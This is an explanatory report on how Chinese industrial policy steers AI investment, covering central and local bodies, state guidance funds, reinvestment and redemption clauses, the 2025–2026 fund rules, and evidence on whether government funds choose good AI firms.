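# How Chinese industrial policy steers AI investment and affects AI safety rules

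## What tools does the Chinese state use to steer AI?

Through industrial policy, China's Communist Party and government try to direct money, companies and officials towards building and using artificial intelligence (AI). Their tools include state investment funds, specially designated cities, numerical targets and subsidies for computing power. The state relies mostly on incentives because much of the development is done by private companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the best-known Chinese models. *China's Techno-Industrial Strategy in the Xi Era* (DiPippo, Sine and Lenain, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes a deliberate division of labour in which state-owned companies keep the capital-heavy and security-sensitive industries and private firms get the fast-moving ones, including AI. The central leadership in Beijing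 steers these private firms with incentives, official designations and political oversight.

### Who sets priorities and who pays

The central government decides which technologies to prioritise, but provinces, cities and urban districts spend most of the money, because local governments carry out most public spending in China and control the land, investment companies and subsidies that an AI firm might want. Beijing sets out its priorities in plans and notices, and each level of government below it writes its own version. Hanming Fang, Ming Li and Guangli Lu, economists cited by DiPippo and colleagues, found about 770,000 industrial-policy documents among some 3 million Chinese government documents from 2000 to 2022. They also found that central documents lean towards strategic industries and innovation, while city documents lean towards emerging industries, employment and urbanisation.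 A minister may therefore back AI to reduce dependence on American technology, while a mayor may back it to create jobs and develop a new business district.

Five central bodies matter most in steering AI. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), formed in 2003, is the central planning ministry. It drafts the five-year plans and tries to keep ministries and regions from working against each other. In October 2026 the party and the cabinet gave the NDRC and the office of the party's top economic commission the joint job of coordinating high-tech development across regions and monitoring the results. *中共中央 国务院关于发展新质生产力的意见* (2026), published in full by Xinhua, sets out this assignment.

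The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), founded in 2008, turns broad priorities into programmes for particular industries. Its June 2026 guidelines on AI and telecommunications are a typical example, setting out 17 tasks in four areas, with goals for 2028 and 2030 (Global Times, *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines to chart AI and digital infrastructure*, 2026). The Ministry of Finance manages the central budget and allocates the quotas that cap each province's borrowing through bonds. The Ministry of Science and Technology used to be involved in applied industrial technology as well as research, and it named the first AI pilot zones. Since a reorganisation in 2023, it has concentrated on basic research and the design of the research system, and MIIT has taken over most of the applied work.

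The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content and public generative AI services. A company must complete the CAC's filing procedure before launching such a service. Provincial cyberspace offices handle the first stage of that procedure, and they work under the same provincial party leadership that tries to attract AI companies.

Party commissions sit above the ministries. Xi Jinping, the party's general secretary, has used them to centralise strategy, most recently with a Central Science and Technology Commission in 2023. But central control is weaker at lower levels of government. DiPippo and colleagues point out that a city's development and reform commission and industry bureau still answer mainly to the city government. City planners may therefore back a mayor who wants another data centre, even if planners in Beijing think the city has enough.

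Tight budgets have strained this relationship further. Local governments long relied on selling land to property developers for revenue. After Beijing restricted developers' borrowing in 2020, land sales collapsed, and by 2025 China's consolidated budget deficit had reached 9% of gross domestic product (GDP). Direct subsidies, tax breaks and government procurement have levelled off or fallen since about 2022.

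Beijing has responded by taking back control, and it now wants fewer and better projects. *China's Next-Generation Industrial Policy* (Boullenois, Black and Caruso, 2026), a Rhodium Group study for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, describes the central authorities consolidating state investment funds and cutting wasteful local subsidies. Many local governments, however, have a new reason to want more projects. In *盛松成：地方政府布局AI应避免“重投资、轻消费”*, the economist Sheng Songcheng and two co-authors (Sheng, Wang and Long, 2026) argue that these governments now treat AI infrastructure as the successor to property, under the illusion that it will restart growth and refill the treasury.

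### Why officials favour quick results

The careers of local leaders in China depend on cadre evaluation, the system the Communist Party uses to assess and promote officials. Party authorities one level up assess these leaders, who do not face competitive elections. The party also rotates local leaders, usually after three to five years in a post.

Together, the two practices encourage officials to favour projects that show results quickly. For example, a newly appointed city party secretary might have to choose between a computing centre and a programme to train machine-learning researchers. The secretary can announce the centre in the first year, borrow for it in the second and open it in the third, and the spending counts towards local growth from the day construction starts. The debts fall due later, when the secretary has probably moved on. The researchers may take ten years to produce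 anything a superior would notice, and a later secretary will get the credit.

Xi has added broader performance indicators to officials' evaluations. Drawing on a meta-analysis of promotion studies by Lei Liu and colleagues, DiPippo and colleagues judge that these indicators have so far had little effect on careers and that economic growth remains the main route to promotion. They suspect that some of the newer indicators make matters worse. An official whose superiors ask for rapid growth in advanced industries has good reason to copy what the next city is building. Sheng and colleagues, writing from inside China, describe the same habit and say that officials now see launching more projects as an achievement in itself.

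At a conference on urban policy in July 2025, Xi complained that people launching projects always mention the same few things, including AI and computing power, and asked, "Should every province in the country be doing so?" Officials' promotion incentives explain much of this overlap, though perhaps not all of it. In August, the cabinet sent its new national AI programme to every provincial government.

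### What each instrument can compel

A guidance fund is an investment fund that a government body creates to put public and private money into favoured industries. The government can attach conditions to the money, such as opening a local office or factory, and a company that signs the contract has to meet them. The government cannot force private investors to join the fund, and a company with better offers can decline the money.

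A pilot zone is a city or district that the central government names to try out AI policies and applications. This status lets local officials experiment and gives them a reason to spend, but it does not itself provide funding or require companies to move there or adopt AI.

Targets are numbers with deadlines, such as a share of the population using AI by a certain year. They bind officials through cadre evaluation and influence state-owned enterprises, whose senior managers the party appoints. Private companies can ignore a target without breaking the law.

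A computing voucher is a local subsidy that refunds part of what a company pays to rent AI computing power. It helps firms that already have a use for computing power, but does little for a firm that lacks a product or customers. The sums are modest. Sheng and colleagues put combined annual spending on vouchers and construction subsidies at 100 million yuan in Beijing, 129 million yuan (under $20 million) in Shenzhen and 50 million yuan in Hubei province.

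None of the four tools lets an official order a private company to invest. The CAC, by contrast, can keep a public AI service off the market. A local government that wants an AI company to both thrive and comply therefore has mostly incentives to help it grow, but shares in the power to force it to comply.

### From the 2017 plan to October 2026

The State Council, China's cabinet, released the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. It set the goal of making China the world's "primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Core AI industries were to exceed 150 billion yuan in size by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. Related industries were to exceed 1 trillion, 5 trillion and 10 trillion yuan by the same dates, though these totals depend heavily on which companies are counted as "related".

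The State Council's plan also set out many of the tools used locally, including AI pilot demonstrations, national AI industrial parks and low-cost workspaces for start-ups. It listed "market-dominant" among its basic principles, meaning that companies would choose their own technical approaches while the government handled planning, policy support, regulation and ethical rules. The plan included safety goals from the start. By 2025, China was to have its first AI laws and regulations and be able to assess and control AI security risks. MIIT soon followed with a three-year action plan, published in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018), which gave industry some specific targets to meet by 2020.

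In August 2025 the State Council issued AI Plus, the national programme to spread AI through the economy. The emphasis had moved from the size of the AI industry to how widely people and firms use its products. The translation accompanying Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* gives adoption targets of over 70% by 2027 and over 90% by 2030.

The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 followed in March 2026. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counted 52 mentions of AI in it, up from six in the 2021 plan. Paul Triolo, another contributor, highlighted its practical tools: government purchases of computing services, the leasing of computing power, cheaper computing for small and medium-sized firms, and national bases for testing AI applications. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China read the plan's call for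 "orderly construction" as Beijing's attempt to regain control over where new data centres are built. Local governments had raced to build them to hit digital targets, often without regard to demand.

Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* (2026) describes guidelines on advanced industry that the party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued on 9 October 2026. The guidelines endorse AI Plus in full and threaten to hold officials accountable for major losses from blind investment.

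### Two tests

A policy tool works if it moves investment that would not have moved anyway and the result is worth the cost.

The effect of Chinese policy on AI investment is hard to measure because the industry was growing before the state took much interest in it. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) observed in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that the country's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. A rise in AI investment after 2017 is therefore very weak evidence that the 2017 plan worked. Measuring the plan's effect would require comparing what happened with what would have happened without it, which nobody can observe directly.

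The way the state chooses its beneficiaries also makes the policy's effect harder to measure. In the 2017 plan, the State Council asked for pilots in places where "the AI foundation is favorable" and the potential greater. This is a sensible way to choose pilot sites, but cities with strong universities and many software firms would probably have outgrown the average city without any designation, so a simple comparison overstates the policy's effect. Relocation can also distort the results. If a subsidy persuades a company to move from one city to another, the receiving city can report a real gain, but the country as a whole may have gained no AI investment.

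The second test is what the state got for its money. An instrument can pass the first test by moving investment and still fail this one. For example, subsidies might give a poor inland city a data centre it would never otherwise have had, but the investment is wasted if the data centre then stands idle. The costs include the subsidy, the debt that the city takes on, and whatever else it could have done with the funds.

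Whether the policy is worth it also depends on its aim. DiPippo and colleagues argue that under Xi the priority has shifted from growth and catching up towards national security and technological self-reliance. A chip venture that loses money for a decade may still be valuable to Beijing if it provides a supplier that Washington cannot cut off. This is a legitimate defence of some losses, but it could also excuse almost any failed project, so it needs evidence that the venture reduced dependence on foreign suppliers.

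No reliable figure exists for what the Chinese state spends on AI, which would be the ideal starting point for the second test. China does not publish detailed budget breakdowns by economic function, and it does not disclose the value of its subsidies in its notifications to the World Trade Organization. The finance ministry reports budget spending on science and technology, the statistics bureau reports research spending by source of funds, and listed companies report the subsidies they receive. These series cover different parts of state support and cannot simply be added together. Cheap loans from state banks, preferences in government procurement and regulatory favours are largely impossible to total precisely.

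Estimates of the overall size of China's industrial policy depend heavily on method. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, conservatively estimated it at 1.7% of GDP for 2019, compared with 0.39% for the United States and 0.67% for South Korea. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated roughly 4% for 2023. The years differ, but DiPippo, who also led the CSIS study, and his RAND colleagues trace most of the gap to two choices by the IMF team. It put a market value on cheap credit and land, and it assumed that unlisted companies receive subsidies at the same rate as listed ones. They doubt the second assumption because listed companies may not be representative of the rest, so the 4% could be too high. But both studies leave out procurement preferences and regulatory protection, which would raise both estimates.

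State spending on AI is even harder to measure because AI is not a distinct budget category. A subsidised computing centre may appear in the accounts as infrastructure, and a grant for factory robots as manufacturing support. A city's announcement of a 10 billion yuan fund is a commitment, and far less may eventually reach AI companies. If a state bank lends to a city's investment company, which then puts the money into a guidance fund, the same money can be counted three times. Some costs never appear in a public budget. DiPippo and colleagues find that Beijing is relying more on mandates, which leave firms and other institutions to bear part of the expense. They regard it as an open question whether this is more efficient or merely accumulates unfunded obligations.

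## How does guidance-fund money reach an AI company?

Guidance-fund money usually passes through several other funds before it reaches a company. In *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) traced the holdings of 1,863 Chinese government funds and found that 82% of the funds' transactions, and 73% of the money, went into intermediate funds rather than firms that produce goods or services. Many of those funds had then invested in further funds, so the economists had to go four layers down to match more than 90% of the investments to specific companies.

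Most of these funds are limited partnerships, the usual legal form for venture capital. Limited partners supply most of the money but do not manage it. A general partner chooses the companies, commonly for an annual fee of 2% and a fifth of the profits, according to *The Rise of Government Venture Capital in China* (Cheng, Xu and Yang, 2026). A guidance fund often raises money from its own limited partners and then becomes a limited partner in smaller funds that private firms manage.

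### One yuan's journey

The national venture capital guidance fund, which the NDRC and the Ministry of Finance launched on 26 December 2025, is a good example to trace because officials have described each of its tiers.

The finance ministry raised the fund's 100 billion yuan by issuing ultra-long government bonds, The Edge Singapore reported. The money went into a national fund company whose chairman, Huo Fupeng, also runs an NDRC innovation centre. The central government is the only investor at this level, and it wants progress in strategic technologies such as chips, quantum computing and AI. Guo Fangming, a finance ministry official, compared the fund to an "angel investor" that absorbs early risks so that others will follow (Xinhua, *China unveils national venture capital guidance fund to boost innovation*, 2025).

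The national company passes the yuan to one of three regional funds, which cover Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta and the Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area. Local governments, centrally owned state enterprises and financial institutions can add their own money to these funds. A local government that contributes generally hopes to attract companies, jobs and tax revenue to its own area. Each regional fund then chooses sub-funds to back and makes some direct investments. On launch day, the three regional funds signed letters of intent with 49 sub-funds and 27 companies or projects.

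The sub-fund picks the start-up. Its manager, typically a private venture capital firm, wants a profit and a track record that will help it raise its next fund. *State VC fund primed to back future sectors* (Ouyang, 2025) reports that no regional fund may be the largest investor in one of these sub-funds, that their average size may not exceed 1 billion yuan, and that at least 70% of their capital must go to seed-stage and early-stage companies.

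The start-up's founder gives up shares in return for the money and wants as few conditions as possible. Cheng and colleagues cite a field experiment by Colonnelli and co-authors in which Chinese firms often resisted state-linked investors because such investors tend to interfere in management.

On paper, officials do not choose which companies receive the money. The General Office of the State Council's *Guiding Opinions* on government investment funds (2025) forbid departments to use administrative means to interfere in specific investment decisions, though departments may appoint observers. The Fujian provincial finance department's *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (2025) is slightly softer, stating that departments "generally" do not take part in decisions or name projects.

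In *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, which is based partly on interviews with Chinese investors and start-up employees, Wang reports that guidance-fund managers are often much more hands-on than Western limited partners. Some require the general partner to consult them on every decision, and some veto or select companies themselves. Beraja and colleagues also say that government agencies keep a veto. The private manager at the end of the chain may therefore have less freedom than the legal structure suggests.

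### Why cities set up their own funds

Most guidance funds are local. Fujian's finance department says a fund's money can come from the general budget, the budget for earmarked government revenues, or the budget for income from state-owned companies. A province or city can invest directly or give the money to a state-owned company to invest on its behalf. Beraja and colleagues name tax revenue and land sales as the main budget sources, so the collapse in land sales has hurt these funds too.

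Cities turned to funds partly because Beijing made subsidies harder to pay. In 2014 the national legislature amended the Budget Law to bring all government revenue and spending onto the books and to restrict local borrowing. That December the State Council also stopped local governments from setting their own subsidy rates. Officials still needed growth to win promotion, and funds were an approved way to pursue that growth. Wuhan announced in 2015 that it would move industrial money from subsidies into equity investments.

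Cheng and colleagues tested this explanation by comparing cities that had relied heavily on subsidies before the reform with cities that had not. For each extra percentage point in a city's earlier subsidy rate, government venture investment rose by 0.4% after 2014. They found no sign that the two groups had been diverging beforehand. The estimate supports the idea that tighter budgets pushed cities towards funds, although the reported effect is small. Beraja and colleagues also attribute the boom to rivalry among local officials and encouragement from Beijing. Local governments created an average of 238 funds a year from 2013 to 2018, but the pace had fallen to about 115 a year well before the latest rules.

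### How large the funds are

Reports on guidance funds often mix up three measures. Target capital is what a fund's sponsors hope to raise. Committed capital is what investors have promised, and paid-in capital is what they have handed over.

Wang, using data from the Chinese research firm Zero2IPO, reports that 2,178 guidance funds had 7.7 trillion yuan (about $1.1 trillion) in committed capital at the end of 2024. This total includes funds for building infrastructure through public-private partnerships. The other 2,023 funds had 6.44 trillion yuan in commitments, about 62% of their 10.39 trillion yuan target.

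Much of the gap between published estimates comes from this choice of measure. 杨 (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金*, gives a target of 12.19 trillion yuan at the end of 2023, but quotes a political adviser's figure of about 4.5 trillion under management in June 2024. The second figure is probably closer to what managers could invest, though it is not strictly a paid-in total.

The AI share of this money is even harder to estimate. In Beraja and colleagues' data, AI firms received 23% of government funds' investment. But they used official registration records to count 1.4 million firms as AI firms, and only a tiny fraction of these can be developing advanced models. Applying the 23% to the 7.7 trillion yuan would also count promised money as invested.

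The main national funds are easier to list:

| Fund | Date | Billion yuan | What to know about the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | 138.7 | Chips only |
| Big Fund, second phase | 2019 | 204 | Chips only |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 | Part of it finances the national AI fund |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 | Overlaps with the row above |
| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 | Central government money; the goal is 1,000 with outside investors |

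The Big Fund's purpose is to build a Chinese supply chain for semiconductors. The finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank provided most of its money. It has backed the chipmaker SMIC, the memory producer YMTC and equipment suppliers such as NAURA. AI developers benefit indirectly if these companies can replace the advanced chips and tools that the United States restricts.

The national AI fund invests in AI companies themselves. MIIT and the finance ministry set it up in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip export controls. The fund targets early-stage firms, from suppliers of computing power and data to makers of robots and self-driving vehicles.

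The venture capital guidance fund covers a wider range of technologies. Its announced size is a trillion yuan, but Zhu (2025), in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*, reports that the government has put in a tenth of that. The three regional funds have registered capital of 29.6 billion, 47.1 billion and 45.05 billion yuan, or about 122 billion in total, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025). China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) gives a higher figure of over 50 billion yuan for each fund. Officials plan more than 600 sub-funds. At an average of no more than 1 billion yuan, 600 of them would hold at most 600 billion, so reaching a trillion would take many more sub-funds or a count that includes other investors'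 money in the same deals.

Not all the outside money would be private, either. Chinese officials speak of attracting "social capital", a term that also covers state-owned companies and state banks, according to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the General Office's text. A fund can therefore report that it has attracted a lot of social capital even if the money came from another part of the state.

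### Why state money came to dominate

Before 2018, foreign investors helped finance much of China's technology industry, including Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Wang reports that deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8% of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to roughly 20% in 2023, as relations with the United States worsened. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, chip and quantum companies. The order took effect in January 2025, but many firms pulled back or split off their Chinese businesses in advance. Dollar-denominated funds raised nearly 14% of the money for Chinese venture capital in 2021, but barely 1% by early 2025.

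Private Chinese money did not fill the gap. New asset-management rules in 2018 cut off money from wealth-management products, which had been the largest domestic source of private funding. From 2021 Beijing's campaign against its big internet companies, which included a fine of 18.2 billion yuan for Alibaba, made technology a riskier investment. Investors also lost their favourite way of cashing out when the Chinese and US governments made it harder for Chinese companies to list in New York. By 2024 venture fundraising had fallen to its lowest level in almost a decade.

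In that year state-owned capital supplied 82% of all new money from limited partners. 杨 gives a consistent figure of over 80% of commitments for the first half of 2024, although it includes institutions in which the state has only a minority stake. Both figures show how dependent Chinese fund managers had become on the state. Because they are shares of a shrinking market, they are not evidence that the state was investing several times more than before.

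This dependence gives state investors bargaining power. A fund manager with several interested foreign pension funds can refuse a city's conditions, but one who can raise money only from cities and state companies has to choose between different cities' conditions.

### Reinvestment requirements

One common condition is a reinvestment requirement (*fantou*). A fund or company that takes a local government's money must bring a set amount of investment to that locality, often a multiple of what the government put in.

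Suppose a city puts 100 million yuan into a 500-million-yuan sub-fund and sets a ratio of 1.5. The manager then has to get 150 million yuan invested in the city. This means the city determines where 30% of the sub-fund's capital goes after supplying 20% of it.

Suppose also that the manager finds good local companies for only 90 million yuan. The manager might offer the other 60 million to an AI start-up based elsewhere if it opens a subsidiary in the city. The start-up agrees and spends 20 million on an office and testing centre it did not need, leaving 40 million for the model it wanted to build. If it later raises money from two more cities on similar terms, it may have three such offices.

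The requirement makes sense for the city, because its taxpayers' money might otherwise build up a company in Shenzhen. It also suits officials who expect to move on soon, because a new subsidiary is visible almost at once. The company, however, has to spend time and money on short-term projects in places it might not have chosen. Zhang Chi of the Chinese rating agency Lianhe argues in *新规破解科创投资痛点* (2026) that some funds have focused so much on attracting business that they favour the number of projects over their quality and have even invested in property.

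### Redemption clauses

A redemption clause requires the company to buy back the investor's stake, with interest, if the company misses a goal such as listing on a stock market by a certain date. According to Wang, more than 80% of Chinese venture capital and private equity deals include one, and in roughly two-thirds of cases the founder is also personally liable.

Suppose an investor puts 100 million yuan into a robotics start-up, which promises to list within five years or buy back the shares for the original investment plus 8% simple interest a year. If it has not listed after five years, it owes 140 million yuan. If it has only 50 million in the bank and the founder has guaranteed the payment, the founder is personally liable for the remaining 90 million.

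The start-up received the money as an investment but now owes it like a loan. The founder therefore has good reason, from the beginning, to choose a simpler robot that can produce sales figures for a listing application in year four over a much riskier research project that might pay off in year eight.

As listings have become harder to obtain, investors have started to enforce these clauses aggressively. They have pursued founders' personal assets and had founders who could not pay put on a national debtor blacklist. Under guidance from the Supreme People's Court, an investor must now use a buyback right within six months of the missed goal, so one who would rather give the company two more years risks losing the right. When a company has several investors and little cash, each also has a reason to claim first.

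Government funds are only one cause. The 80% figure also covers private investors' deals, and any investor who cannot sell shares on a stock market will look for another way to get their money back. But state investors have another reason to want the clause, because a manager who loses public money may have to explain the loss to auditors and superiors.

### From twenty years to five

Guidance funds are supposed to supply what Chinese officials call patient capital, and on paper they often run for 15 to 20 years. The national venture capital guidance fund has ten years to invest and another ten to sell its stakes. The funds further down the chain have less time. In the southern city of Xiamen, for instance, funds that back young technology companies get more flexible terms, but even they may last at most 12 years under the city government's *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025).

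Wang estimates that by the time the money reaches a company, the 20-year horizon has often shrunk to a demand for returns within three to five years. That fits the incentives of rotating officials and managers whose own funds are about to expire. But the estimate relies on interviews and typical contract terms, and Wang gives no data on how long funds actually hold their shares. Some state investors may well wait longer for returns than their contracts require.

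### The January 2025 rules

The central government knows about these problems. In January 2025 the General Office of the State Council issued the first national guidelines devoted to government investment funds at every level. To curb competition between cities, it ruled that governments "shall not" set up funds to attract investment to their area, but it only "encouraged" them to reduce or remove reinvestment ratios. A city that already has a fund can therefore keep its ratio without breaking the rules.

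The General Office also tried to make fund managers less afraid of losses. It said evaluators should not judge a fund simply by the profit or loss of one project or one year, and governments should work out when to excuse managers who followed the rules and did their research properly. Shanghai's state-assets regulator has since adopted trial rules of this kind for the companies it oversees, according to its explanation of new fund guidelines from April 2026.

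Under other provisions, sub-funds should in principle invest directly in companies, to stop money from passing through ever more layers. Local governments may not finance their contributions with hidden debt or force state companies or banks to contribute. Counties need approval from a higher level of government to set up a new fund, and no government should in principle have more than one fund for the same industry.

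This last rule repeats a ban on duplicate funds from the finance ministry's 2015 interim measures (*政府投资基金暂行管理办法*). Local governments went on to create hundreds more funds a year after those measures, and Beijing's need to repeat the ban a decade later suggests that the first one did little.

In May 2025, Xiamen issued measures that cite the State Council's guidelines as their basis and upgrade a 5 billion yuan fund to focus on AI, biomedicine and other new industries. The city plans to choose three to five investment firms to work with and to rank them partly on how many projects settle in Xiamen. The rankings will largely decide which firms get more public money. The arrangement has no fixed reinvestment ratio, but the rankings give firms much the same incentive to bring companies to the city.

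### The 2026 rules

In January 2026 the NDRC and three other ministries issued trial measures on where government funds may invest. Funds may not invest in industries the state classes as restricted or obsolete. They may not provide guarantees, trade derivatives or disguise loans as equity in ways that add to hidden local debt. Each province must draw up a list of priority industries for its funds, file it with the NDRC and in principle change it no more than once a year.

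Before a department sets up a fund, it must consult the development and reform commission at the same level of government. This may be a weak check, since a city's commission would have to object to a fund that its own mayor wants.

The NDRC also published a scoring system for existing funds. Fit with national policy counts for 60% of the score, support for regional strategies and the layout of industry for 30%, and how well the fund carries out its work for 10%. According to Zhang, a fund gets three points if its contracts contain no reinvestment requirement, and none if the required reinvestment ratio exceeds 1.5. It gets another three if it doesn't require companies to move their registered address. It can earn five points by putting at least 70% of its money into small and early-stage companies, or by holding its investments for an average of five years.

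The scores matter because the NDRC has linked them to budgets, decisions on whether a fund continues, and assessments of fund managers (Zhu, 2026, *China Issues First National Framework for Gov't Investment Funds*). Still, a fund that ignores the advice on reinvestment and relocation loses only six points out of 100. A mayor may accept that loss to gain a new AI company. The hypothetical city above, with a ratio of exactly 1.5, would not trigger the automatic zero.

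The scoring system may also undermine the ministries' aim of stopping cities from all investing in the same things. Huanqiu's *四部门重磅发文,政府投资基金力挺新质生产力* (2026) lists generative AI, humanoid robots and projects under AI Plus among the fields that earn credit. A local fund can earn ten points by keeping at least 90% of its investments within its province's priority list. This will spread the money out if provinces write different lists, but it will reward the crowding that Xi complained about if most of them put AI near the top.

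In June 2026 the State Council's General Office tightened the limits again, in guidelines covering the whole private fund industry. Counties and urban districts may not, in principle, set up new government funds. Provinces must push similar funds to merge, which the 2025 guidelines had only encouraged. The rating agency Dagong, in *从扩规模到提质量* (2026), expects counties to set up almost no new funds for a year or two. The General Office also promised rules on "bet-on agreements", the Chinese term for contracts that include redemption clauses. Until regulators write those rules, founders can still be held to the redemption clauses they have signed.

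The June guidelines also hold local governments responsible for their funds under the principle of "who initiates, approves, is responsible", which lawyers at Han Kun Law Offices (2026) highlight. This could discourage vanity projects, but both this principle and the October threat to punish officials for blind investment are hard to reconcile with the promise to tolerate losses. A fund manager considering an unproven AI start-up cannot know in advance whether a failure would be treated as a normal risk or as blind investment. The safest course is therefore to buy what other state funds are buying and insist on a redemption clause.

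## Do guidance funds pick good AI companies?

Many AI companies backed by guidance funds have grown, but researchers have not shown that the funds choose better than private investors or that the results were worth the money. Beraja and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on AI, with data through mid-2023. Studies of guidance funds or industrial policy across all sectors help show which of the AI findings are reliable.

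### Where the money went

Beraja and colleagues combined two commercial databases of venture deals with ownership records for every registered Chinese company. They linked the 1,863 government funds to 45,419 companies through 6,514 intermediate funds. They put the total at $912 billion, but they call this the funds' capital in one place and money invested in another, so the funds may not have spent all of it.

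AI firms received $184 billion of the $912 billion, or 20%. This is slightly below the 23% the economists give as AI's share of investment. The gap may exist because they could not trace every investment to a company.

The larger problem is the study's broad definition of an AI firm. The 1.4 million companies it counted only had to describe their business with a term such as "big data", "robotics" or "automation", so a company that installs conveyor belts could qualify. Government funds had invested in only 9,623 of them, at an average of about $19 million each. A Stanford University brief on the study, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, wrongly describes the money as going to all 1.4 million.

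Government funds put 23% of their money into AI firms, barely more than the 21% that private funds did under the same definition. This comparison is more reliable than either figure alone, because any error in the definition affects both. The makeup of the government funds' portfolios is therefore weak evidence that they steered money towards AI. They may still have increased the total amount going into AI, and private investors may have been following official priorities themselves.

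Government guidance funds steered investment towards different places than private funds did. Private funds cluster in rich coastal provinces, and many poorer provinces have almost none. Government funds match the distribution of AI firms much more closely, with a slight tilt towards poorer provinces. However, Cheng and colleagues mapped individual deals and found that venture investment overall, including the government's, is still concentrated on the coast.

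A fund in a poor province also does not necessarily invest there. Wei, Ang and Jia (2023), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Government Guidance Funds in China*, examined 1,849 guidance funds and interviewed five people in Beijing who knew the industry. By 2021, only 26% of the funds had raised as much as they planned. Only 34% had made any investment, and just over half of these funds were in the east.

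One idle fund was in Guiyang, the capital of Guizhou, a poor inland province. In 2016 the city and an insurance investment fund set up China's first guidance fund for big data, hoping to attract 100 to 150 billion yuan. The province's governor, Chen Min'er, had made big data his development strategy, but the party moved him to Chongqing in July 2017. Wei and colleagues found no record of any investment by the fund up to 2021. A private equity executive they interviewed said that new leaders tend to neglect their predecessors' funds and start their own. The executive also blamed the local economy, where few businesses needed big-data services and so few start-ups offered them.

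The 34% figure is probably too low because Wei and colleagues relied on Zero2IPO's records, which miss some deals. Beraja and colleagues added ownership records and found that almost all the funds in their data held some AI investment. In an earlier report, China's national auditors sampled 36 funds in 11 provinces and found that six had made no investments. Some guidance funds are idle, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that two-thirds of them are.

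### Faster growth from a lower base

Beraja and colleagues judged AI companies by the number of software products each had made. The table compares AI companies that had government or private venture money with those that had neither.

| Difference from AI firms without venture money | Government money | Private money |
|---|---|---|
| Software products before the investment | 1.1 more | 3.1 more |
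| Software products by 2023, adjusted for age and earlier output | 6.3 more | 14.4 more |
| Growth in software products, with the same adjustment | 507 percentage points higher | 380 percentage points higher |

Government funds chose companies with weaker software records, and those companies then grew faster in percentage terms. Beraja and colleagues go too far in concluding that this performance is at odds with theories that stress corruption, bureaucratic bias or waste.

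Companies that start small can show faster percentage growth while adding fewer products. A company that goes from one product to six grows by 500%, while one that goes from three to fifteen grows by only 400% despite adding twelve products rather than five. After the economists adjusted for earlier output, the gap in growth rates remained, but the companies with private money were far ahead in total output. Which kind of investor looks better therefore depends on whether the reader compares growth rates or total output.

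Companies with government money outperformed those with no venture money, but that comparison means little. The second group contains more than a million registered firms, and most of them probably never looked for a venture investor or tried to grow quickly.

Another problem with counting software products is that a simple phone app and a large language model each count as one. The measure may also undervalue companies that make machines. Cheng and colleagues found that government funds invest more in manufacturing than private funds do, and prefer older companies with more registered capital. Some of the companies with "weaker" records may therefore have been established equipment makers that had little reason to write software.

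Selection bias is the hardest problem to fix because fund managers back companies they expect to grow, and promising companies can choose among investors. The economists adjusted for each company's age, province and past software, but not for what a manager learned from meeting the founder, which they could not observe. They also warn that the deal databases may over-represent prominent, late-stage and successful investments, which would make any group of investors look good.

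Companies may also grow after an investment because they receive other help. Beraja and colleagues found that companies in a government fund's hometown looked much like the fund's other companies before it invested, but by 2023 had produced about 1.7 more software products, against an average of 19.5. They attribute the difference to the fund's local knowledge. The extra output could also reflect favours, because a city can give its own companies contracts, land and cheap loans after investing. But private funds have fewer favours to give, and their hometown advantage was even larger, at 4.8 products. Local knowledge therefore plausibly explains part of the difference.

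Despite these objections, two descriptive findings hold: government funds spread their money more widely than private funds, and they back AI companies that have produced less software. Those companies increased their software output quickly, but from a lower base. The study does not establish that government funds are better at spotting talent or that their money caused the growth.

### What did the public get for the money?

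Beraja and colleagues did not measure profits, losses or the prices at which funds sold their shares. They say more evidence is needed on whether the innovation justified the investment and whether other policies would have produced more.

Official evaluations have not supplied the missing evidence. When the NDRC set criteria for judging guidance funds in 2018, it gave no weight to financial performance while a fund was still investing, and only 20% once the fund was selling its stakes. Wei and colleagues cite a brokerage's figures showing that the first phase of the Big Fund, a prominent chip fund, put 31.3 billion yuan into 19 listed companies and recorded a 125% return from 2014 to 2019. That impressive return came from chips in a favourable period, so it doesn't indicate what a typical city fund earned on AI.

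Cheng and colleagues tested whether Chinese cities got better value for money when they moved from subsidies to venture funds. They used data from 2009 to 2021 on these cities and on 415,662 venture investments, about 107,000 of them made by government funds. Their test relies on the 2014 budget reform, which most affected the cities where subsidies had been highest.

The effect on government investment is larger than it appears in Cheng and colleagues' introduction. Their regression uses the logarithm of a city's earlier subsidy rate, so the 0.4% rise is better read as applying to each 1% difference in the rate than to each percentage point. On that reading, a city with twice the subsidy rate of another made about 30% more government venture investments after the reform than it otherwise would have.

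The same calculation gives the other results for a city with twice the earlier subsidy rate:

- About 5% fewer new firms opened, although the new firms had slightly more registered capital.
- The number of patent applications did not clearly change.
- Patents granted rose by about 18%, but this result disappeared when the economists allowed each province to follow its own trend.
- Citations of the city's patents, a rough measure of their quality, rose by more than half, and this result held up.

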